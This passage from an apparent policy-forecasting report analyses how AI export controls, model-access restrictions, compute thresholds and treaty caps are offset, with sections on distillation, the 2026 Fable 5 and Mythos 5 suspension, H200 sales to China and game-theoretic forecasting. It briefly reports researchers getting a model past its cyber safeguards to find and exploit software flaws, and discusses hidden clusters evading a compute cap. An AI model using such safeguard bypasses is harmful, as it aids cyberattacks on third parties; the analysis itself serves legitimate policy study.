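That is probably right for controls as loose as the present ones. DeepSeek developed five of the catalogued innovations using a combined 5 × 10²³ operations, which 10,000 H800s could supply in a day and a half. But the count of half depends heavily on old discoveries that needed little compute. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations, over a thousand times as many as the transformer. Barnett finds that the compute required has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. The catalogue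 also understates the compute required by omitting failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed developers keep secret. However, it overstates the requirement by ignoring that researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate how much compute each advance saves and whether the saving depends on scale. Simply counting innovations would give a small tweak the same weight as the transformer. The researchers estimate that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixtures of experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and they class both as dependent on large amounts of compute. Advances that work at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word order, each reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7.

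Sanderson and colleagues tested their division of methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent by training small models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods performed badly in the smaller model and had roughly no net effect in the larger one, as expected. A combination of three supposedly compute-independent methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they work equally well at any scale. The models were tiny, and the runs stopped long before training was complete. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls cannot stop all progress, but by their own figures, the gains that are hardest to get without compute also appear to be the largest.

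Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, go further. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360 times:

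| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6 |

At a small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the total efficiency gain might be only 20-fold. Developers with more compute have therefore gained much more from the same published ideas. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

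The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the main result extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI described the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper as "heroic". The experiments also leave out better data and post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. A developer like DeepSeek, training with 10²⁴ operations, is far from the scale at which the gains shrink to 20-fold.

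Barnett's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The transformer took little compute to invent, but exploiting it takes a lot. A chip restriction may therefore do little to stop a developer from discovering or reading about the next such idea, yet still reduce how much the developer gains from using it. In figures that Epoch AI takes from the earlier version, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 to 26 times as compute grew thirtyfold. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of a rival's compute would get roughly half the rival's gain from an idea of this kind.

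### Copying methods

Restricted developers can also copy what leaders discover. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Copying helps less than this suggests. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Leaders copy followers too, especially when followers publish their work. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything they need.

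### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and even a true accusation doesn't show how much the copied data improved a model.

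The amount of data collected gives a rough indication of whether a distillation campaign could transfer a model's abilities. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. The alleged campaign against Gemini used 100,000 prompts, and the answers would have had to average 40,000 tokens to reach that total. It was therefore probably too small to transfer the model's abilities broadly, though it could have helped with a narrow skill. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times the amount in the R1 example.

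The compute saved by distillation is harder to estimate. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it saved at most a factor of six in that case. Epoch AI judges that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation alone would leave those two well short of matching it.

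The choice of benchmark can distort the estimate badly. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba:

| Model | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86 percent of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. The science test, GPQA, uses four-option questions, so guessing alone would earn about 25 percent. A forecaster who looked only at mathematics would conclude that distillation replaces nearly all the missing compute.

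Distillation lets a developer reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, so it can help the developer catch up with a stronger model but will rarely put it ahead. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale trial-and-error training, and the developer has to supply the compute for this training itself. A leading developer can also keep its strongest model private, although how long the model will stay private has to be forecast separately.

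The offset share should include only the extra distillation that a restriction causes. Training on a stronger model's answers takes little compute, so a company with all the chips it wanted might well do it too. If distillation would have cut the company's compute needs by a factor of two anyway, and scarcity raises that to three, it contributes a factor of 1.5 to k. Estimates of catch-up progress such as MIRI's may already include some of this gain, so adding distillation separately risks counting it twice.

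Multiplying separate gains can also overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their improvements, the total saving was 7.9 times, while the product of the individual savings was 21.7. On a logarithmic scale, the actual saving was about two-thirds of the product. Suppose a forecaster estimates that scarcity leads to a gain of 1.5 times from better methods and 1.5 times from extra distillation. Multiplying them gives a k of 2.25 and an offset share of 31 percent in the example of a developer cut to a fifth of its compute. If the two gains overlap as much as those in the experiments did, k is about 1.7 and the share falls to 18 percent.

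## Forecasting responses to limits on models, compute thresholds and agreed caps

Distilling a stronger model requires access to it, and a government can take that access away. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasts about such limits are mostly about how long they will keep working, because rivals can match a model much sooner than they can build a chip industry.

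### The June 2026 directive

The two models were versions of one system, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including the company's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

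National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A static forecast would have included the loss to foreigners but not to Americans. It could also have exaggerated each user's loss. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so users lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model they could get.

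The government did not publish its letter, and accounts of why it sent the letter differ. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though it had an interest in that result. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it.

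On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The Commerce Secretary reportedly tied his decision to the company's agreement to look for and address security risks. The restriction therefore seems to have ended because the supplier adapted, changing its product until the government was satisfied.

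### How other states responded

The quickest option for foreign governments was to ask for access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. On 17 June, French President Macron led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). There is no public evidence that these talks hastened the reversal.

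Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes politicians across Europe who wanted the continent to build its own models. One German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had already proposed an investment package worth an estimated €422 billion over ten years, aiming to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven. A forecaster should therefore attribute to the order only what it adds to those plans.

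The same is true of the strong open-weight models that Chinese developers released that summer, which the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) treats as China's way of competing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 34 days after the order, and must have started training it well before June. The order may still have brought such models more users.

### Sovereign capability and the open-weight hedge

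Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, ask how far a state without a leading AI developer can protect itself from another cut-off. They compare such a state to Europe when the United States controlled the only global satellite navigation system open to civilians. Europe built Galileo because it might lose access to GPS, even though it had been allied with Washington for decades. It committed money to Galileo in 2002, but the first services began only in December 2016. Within two years, a political shock such as an AI cut-off is therefore more likely to change budgets and contracts than to produce a competitive European model.

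Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can train such a model. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs at least 130 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. Many national programmes also only shift the dependence elsewhere. About 70 percent of the projects in a CNAS index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

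These states can afford to run open-weight models on their own machines, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. If Washington withdraws a model, government offices and power companies can then switch to one that no foreign government can turn off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights in the country, along with enough chips to run them, and practising the switch. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. At $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch AI's record of the Supermicro case, the chips for one copy would cost about $2 million.

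This hedge could weaken over time. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and an association representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to object. Beijing could also stop its developers from publishing weights. A state would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind the frontier. A model that was five months behind when new releases stopped would be 17 months behind a year later. The offset share from the hedge would therefore start fairly high and then fall.

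### How long a capability stays exclusive

A restriction on a model stops having an effect when the government lifts it, or when someone beyond the government's reach can do the same things. To forecast the second date:

1. Describe the restricted capability as a test with a pass mark.
2. Check whether any unrestricted model already passes.
3. If none does, estimate how long after the restricted model's release one will.
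4. Subtract the time between that release and the restriction, which was three days for Fable 5.

For the technique in the Amazon report, the second step may be enough. If Anthropic's tests were right, a Chinese model could already do the same, so the order withheld no capability of that kind.

More advanced attacks are a different matter. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills. One test was a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Another used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

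| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the network attack (32 steps) | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| V8 flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they compared the models' maximum abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

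The network results suggest that the capability was nearly out already. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt by Kimi K3 succeeds with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

which is about what the closed models achieve in one attempt. Real attempts would not be independent, and since current models make a lot of noise, a competent defender might notice the first few. On the V8 flaws, retrying offers much less hope, because Kimi K3 did not fully succeed on any of them. The samples are small in both cases. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, and none in 41 with a rate of up to 7 percent, if the flaws are equally hard.

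One estimate puts open models' average lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which would mean they match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. They seem likely to match it sooner at breaking into a poorly defended network, and may take longer to match it at exploiting a browser. An average lag also leaves out every skill that open models have yet to match. Suppose they matched three skills after two, four and six months, and have still not matched two others after ten and 12 months. The average lag is four months for the matched skills, but will be at least 6.8 months for all five.

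It's better to forecast each capability's lag as a range. Suppose a forecaster gives the V8 skill a lognormal distribution with a median lag of nine months and a 90% interval of three to 27 months. The chance that the skill is still exclusive is then 73% after six months, 33% after a year and 15% after 18 months. If a year passes without a match, the chance that it stays exclusive for 18 months rises to 45%.

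Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They are probably right, but a restriction that is certain to fail eventually may still delay that spread by a year. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that such a delay matters, because a state without access could suffer real harm in the meantime.

### Compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A training run of that size on H100s would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. American rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The abandoned AI Diffusion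 Rule applied the same threshold to exports of model weights, and California adopted it in 2025 to define the frontier models covered by its safety law, SB 53.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed training compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. They projected the growth of AI compute and how developers would divide it among training runs of different sizes. Their 90% intervals were 103 to 306 models for the lower threshold and 45 to 148 for the higher one. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, so the first interval implies growth of roughly 40 to 95 percent a year. A relative threshold, which covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

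This forecast is static because it does not account for developers changing their plans to stay below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways to do this, such as distilling another model, fine-tuning an existing one or splitting training across reporting boundaries. Under the AI Act's recitals, the compute total should include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, which makes some of these methods harder to use. But Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot independently check them.

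A developer can also train a model below a compute threshold without trying to avoid the rules. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach takes 10²⁵ a year later and drops below the EU threshold soon after. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had found that extra computation improved models more in the later stages of training. That reason would have applied without the AI Act too. A smaller run counts as avoidance only if the developer would have used more computation without the threshold.

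### Testing for avoidance

Economists look for avoidance by checking whether people or firms crowd just below a limit, a pattern they call bunching. They sort the data into narrow bins and fit a smooth curve to the bins far from the limit. The curve gives the number to expect in the bins close to it:

excess = number observed just below the limit − number expected there.

If firms are holding back, there should also be a gap just above the limit.

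Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen applied this idea to French companies in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, began at 50 employees. They found a pile-up of firms just below 50 employees and fewer than expected above. From this distribution, they estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. However, Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier had found in 2010 that the pile-up was much weaker in payroll records than in the figures firms declared to the tax authorities, so some firms evidently declared fewer employees than they had.

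AI data could hardly show such a pattern yet. Suppose 30 models a year use between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If that range is divided into ten bins, each should hold about three models. Chance alone would put seven or more in the bin just below 10²⁵ about 3 percent of the time, so a researcher would want to see at least seven there before suspecting avoidance. The four extra models would have to come from developers who had planned slightly larger runs, but the two bins just above the line would normally hold only six models in total.

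Measurement error makes this worse. Epoch AI regards even its more confident estimates of training compute as accurate only to within a factor of about three. With errors of that size, only about one in seven models would appear in the correct bin. Developers' own figures are more precise, but any bunching in them might reflect what firms report rather than what they do, as in France. People also round to numbers like 10²⁵, which would create bunching even without a law. One check is to compare reports from before and after August 2025, when the EU duties began to apply.

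For now, individual cases are more informative. For example, a developer that bought enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and then reported a run of 9 × 10²⁴ would deserve a closer look.

### Agreed caps and pauses

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide cap on training runs as a "pause button" for dangerous AI development. They acknowledge that better methods would soon make any fixed number outdated, and suggest adjusting the cap whenever a developer reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. The cap has to fall over time to keep the same capabilities out of reach. By contrast, some researchers propose raising the AI Act's threshold to 10²⁶, because it is meant to identify the most advanced models and the frontier keeps moving.

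In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to enforce a cap. The regime he examines would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research into more efficient training. He maps 15 ways it could fail, such as smuggling, algorithmic progress, the release of a dangerous model or a refusal to allow inspections, and marks which cause or worsen others. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model.

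The map gives no probabilities or dates, though Barnett thinks that a pause of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. A simple calculation shows what his argument implies for developers who obey the cap. If a dangerous model needs m times as much computation as the cap allows, and efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, they will be able to train one legally after

ln m / ln g years.

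With m = 10, that is about two years if efficiency triples annually, but under seven months at 60-fold annual growth, the top of the range Barnett cites. Governments can restart this period by lowering the cap.

Lowering the cap does nothing about a hidden project. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today and a secret cluster runs for a year at 40 percent of peak speed. The table gives the number of years until the cluster could train that model in a single one-year run:

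| Efficiency growth per year | 16 hidden H100s | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 21 | 10.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 times | 7.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 times | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The first column matters because Barnett's regime is based on a draft agreement by his colleagues at MIRI that would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If someone learned to train one model across 63 of these clusters, the second column would apply instead. If a hidden stock of 1,000 chips doubled every year, the four years at threefold growth would fall to 2.4 years.

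Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and each tenfold change in that amount shifts the result in the threefold row by two years. Because of this uncertainty, Barnett sees no visible point of no return and wants governments to act early. His institute favours halting advanced AI development, but the uncertainty exists whether or not one shares that aim.

A stronger objection to the growth rates is that they were measured without a cap in place. The highest ones measure how fast followers catch up, often by learning from stronger models, and under a cap there would be no new stronger models to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small clusters also gain less from new methods than large ones do. Both points favour the upper rows of the table. On the other hand, a cap would push researchers towards methods that work on a few chips. If existing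 AI systems also became good enough to do the research, efficiency could grow faster than it ever has.

Barnett's long list may also make failure seem more likely than it is. Fifteen independent dangers with a 5 percent chance each would give a 54 percent chance of at least one. But his dangers are not independent, and several would make a cap harder to enforce but would not end it.

The list matters less if states never agree to a cap, or if they agree and then cheat. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, which would also give states a motive to cheat. Better monitoring would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, at threefold growth,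 a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would be enough. A cap agreed in the next few years would have to rely on cruder methods, such as inspecting data centres and metering their electricity.

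## Predicting what governments and firms will choose

Estimates of what a target of restrictions could buy, build or rent give an upper limit on its adaptation, but it may choose to do much less. In December 2025 the United States offered Chinese companies a better AI chip than any made in China. The companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government let very few in. A forecast of imports based on the number of American licences would have been more than ten times too high.

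### The H200, from offer to halt

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting, says Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million of the chips at roughly $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The plan depended on Beijing's approval, and officials there had held emergency meetings. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200.

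In January the United States began reviewing licence applications for chip exports to China case by case. The conditions included testing in an American laboratory and a limit on exports to China of half the quantity shipped to US customers (Financial Express, 2026). China also seemed to be easing its restrictions. *Acceleration or Autonomy?* (Wang and Delach) reports that Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies had not ordered them. In February a US State Department security review delayed the American licences.

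By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. The size of the licences became public only in November, when a congressional committee released them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May, out of 3.4 million that the sellers had applied for. Tencent, for example, could buy about 75,000 from each company.

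On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had begun. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler described the number sent to mainland China and Hong Kong as "very few". The same month, The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy limited quantities for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run the trained models on Chinese chips.

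ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, the first deliveries to named companies, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). James adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, the main advocate of selling to China, had resigned five days earlier. The United States had released its rule on rented compute the day before. China had also been refusing most deliveries, according to a Georgetown researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Any of these could explain the halt, and outsiders cannot tell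 which did.

Nvidia's chairman said on the same call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The board reinstated him within a week, after President Trump lobbied for him (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). No model of chip policy would have included that sequence, so forecasts of what companies will do need to leave some probability for causes nobody has listed.

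### Two figures that don't fit together

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports. An earlier Reuters story, carried in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, cites two unnamed people for about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. At $27,000 a chip,

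$2.4 billion / $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

600,000 × $27,000 ≈ $16 billion.

Sales in the previous quarter don't account for the rest of the 600,000 chips. Nvidia told investors that H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, which means fewer than 33,000 chips. Sales over the two quarters therefore total at most about 122,000 chips. To have sold all 600,000 for the same revenue, Nvidia would have had to charge around $5,500 per chip.

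Nvidia may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong. Companies normally record a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, and a buyer might refuse to do so without an import permit. But about 225,000 of the chips approved by May were AMD's, which leaves at most 655,000 for Nvidia. For this explanation to hold, nearly all of Nvidia's allowance would have to be in Hong Kong, unless later licences added many more chips. Nearly all of it would also have to have arrived after Kessler's testimony in July. Perhaps the two people were counting chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese buyers, wherever those chips were.

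The sales figure is much more reliable than the 600,000, because Kress gave it to investors and the company would be liable if it were false. The 600,000 is best treated as unconfirmed. The number that reached the mainland is more useful for forecasting China's compute. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to six, they obtained 30,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents in total, or 1 to 2 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China can use.

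Mainland prices confirm that buyers still wanted H200s. By late October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips, while Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million for an eight-chip module. A server includes parts that the module lacks, but not enough to explain a fourfold difference in price. That month, a university paid 437,350 yuan for each of two H200 cards, more than twice the planned price per chip, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Nvidia had told US securities regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

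### Signals of Beijing's restraint

The best evidence was available nearly three weeks before Trump's announcement. The United States had restricted Nvidia's weaker H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, and officials told companies not to buy it. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's 19 November earnings call. Before the restriction, China had bought almost $18 billion worth in roughly five quarters, so sales had fallen to between 1 and 2 percent of their earlier rate. The H200 case involved the same seller, main buyers and governments.

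China had kept out better foreign products before. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares its treatment of the chips to its treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, Beijing refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, was growing. China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic payment there until 2024. Wang and Delach found similar reasoning about chips in Chinese state media, where commentators argued that imports would take customers from domestic chipmakers just when they needed them, and that Washington could withdraw the H200 as suddenly as it had withdrawn the H20.

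Other evidence suggested that Beijing might not keep tight limits on imports. Companies had placed huge orders, and in January Beijing authorised some purchases. A forecaster in December 2025 could reasonably have put the chance of tight import limits through the following summer at 70 or 80 percent, but 95 percent would have been hard to justify.

It was also possible to read too much into Beijing's restraint, because it was rationing chip imports rather than ending them. In June 2026 Brookings said that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their dominance. Nvidia's August outlook assumed no data-centre chip sales to China, but the company sold $2.4 billion worth there that quarter. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, for over $35 billion.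 Brookings may still be right about dominance, since $2.4 billion is about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the cards ordered may never be delivered. A forecast of how many chips Beijing would admit would still have been more useful than a forecast of whether it would admit any.

### Leader–follower games

Forecasters can use game theory to reason about such choices in advance. In a leader–follower game, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, one player commits to a move and the other sees it and picks the best reply. To solve the game, an analyst works out the follower's best reply to each move the leader could make, then finds the move that leaves the leader best off given that reply.

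Suppose Washington is the leader and can ban sales, grant licences that it may withdraw at any time, or guarantee supply for five years. Beijing then either admits chips on a large scale or holds them back. Holding back is worth 0 to Beijing, and large imports are worth

c − h − r × k,

where c is the value of the extra compute, h the harm to domestic chipmakers, r the chance that Washington cuts off supply, and k the cost of a cut-off once companies depend on the chips. Let c be 6, h 3 and k 8. With licences that Washington can withdraw, r might be 0.5, and large imports are worth 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. Beijing holds back. With a guarantee, r might fall to 0.1, and imports are worth 2.2.

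Suppose Washington gains 4 from large chip sales if it can withdraw the licences, but only 2 if it guarantees them, because it then can't tighten controls later. If it grants licences and Beijing refuses the chips, Washington loses 1 because of criticism at home.

| Washington's move | Beijing's best reply | Washington's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | None needed | 0 |
| Licences it can withdraw | Hold back | −1 |
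| Five-year guarantee | Admit | 2 |

A static forecast assumes that Beijing will take whatever is on offer. It credits the licences with 4, recommends them, and gets −1.

The guarantee is the best of the three options only if Beijing believes it. Large imports stop being worthwhile for Beijing once r exceeds 3/8. After the H20, a promise from Washington might not have brought r below that level, in which case a ban is the best option. Leader–follower games assume that the leader can commit itself to a course of action, which governments often cannot do.

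The numbers here are invented, as they usually are when analysts apply such games to politics. A slightly different value for h would reverse Beijing's reply, but with either value the game gives the predicted reply a probability of 100%.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks describe a way to forecast an opponent's choices without knowing what the opponent wants or believes. They had problems such as terrorism in mind. The forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values for each unknown. A computer then draws a set of values, finds the opponent's best reply to a given move, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast probability of a reply is the share of draws in which it comes out best.

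The example above is small enough to do by hand. Suppose c is 4, 6 or 8, h is 1, 3 or 5, and r is 25, 50 or 75 percent, with all 27 combinations equally likely and k still 8. Large imports are Beijing's best reply to revocable licences in ten of the 27, so the forecast is a 37 percent chance of large imports and a 63 percent chance that Beijing holds back. Washington can then expect

(10/27) × 4 − (17/27) × 1 ≈ 0.85

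from the licences, which now look better than a ban. Washington might therefore sensibly make an offer that Beijing will probably refuse.

Others can check how new evidence changes the probabilities. If the H20 episode convinces the forecaster that Beijing puts r at 50 percent or more, the forecaster can rule out nine combinations. Large imports are best in four of the remaining 18, so their probability falls to 22 percent.

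The result depends heavily on the ranges. Raising every value of h by two points would cut the original 37 percent to 15. The method also leads to a regress, because r is Beijing's belief about Washington, whose choices depend on what it expects from Beijing. Analysts usually stop after a step or two and use a rough guess for the rest. The method is still better than using a single set of payoffs, because forecasters who disagree can see which range they disagree about.

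### Role-play experiments

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether people predict the outcomes of conflicts better by acting them out, in a study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2002. He disguised six real disputes and asked participants to choose the outcome of each from a short list. In one, artists occupied a museum to demand financial support from the state. Another was a pay dispute between nurses and their employer. Some participants read the description and used their own judgement. Others played the people in the dispute and negotiated until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast. He also recruited 21 game theorists.

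| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

Unaided judgement did about as well as guessing. Green added two disputes in 2005, and role-play forecasts were again right a little over 60 percent of the time, about twice the rate of the game theorists. Imagining the roles without acting them out does not seem to be enough. In 2011 Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to think carefully about how each party would behave, and only about a third of their forecasts were correct. One likely reason is that each move in a dispute changes the other side's options, which is hard to keep track of in one's head.

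Critics objected that Green had tested game theorists rather than game theory, because the theorists had only a short description and no data for estimating payoffs. The 158 role-plays also cover only six disputes, so if accuracy varies by about 25 points between disputes, the average has a standard error of about 10 points. Green and Armstrong did much of this research, so more replications by other teams would help.

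Role-play is also hard to apply to chip policy because students can play a nurse or a manager fairly well but know little about what a Chinese planning ministry wants. The forecaster has to list the possible outcomes, and may leave out the one that happens. In December 2025, few people would have listed "about 10,000 chips for each large company, with the rest of the allowance kept outside the mainland". Role-play is probably most useful here as a check on the forecaster's own judgment. If a forecaster is sure that Beijing will accept an offer but most groups playing Beijing turn it down, the forecaster should find out why.

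### Wargames

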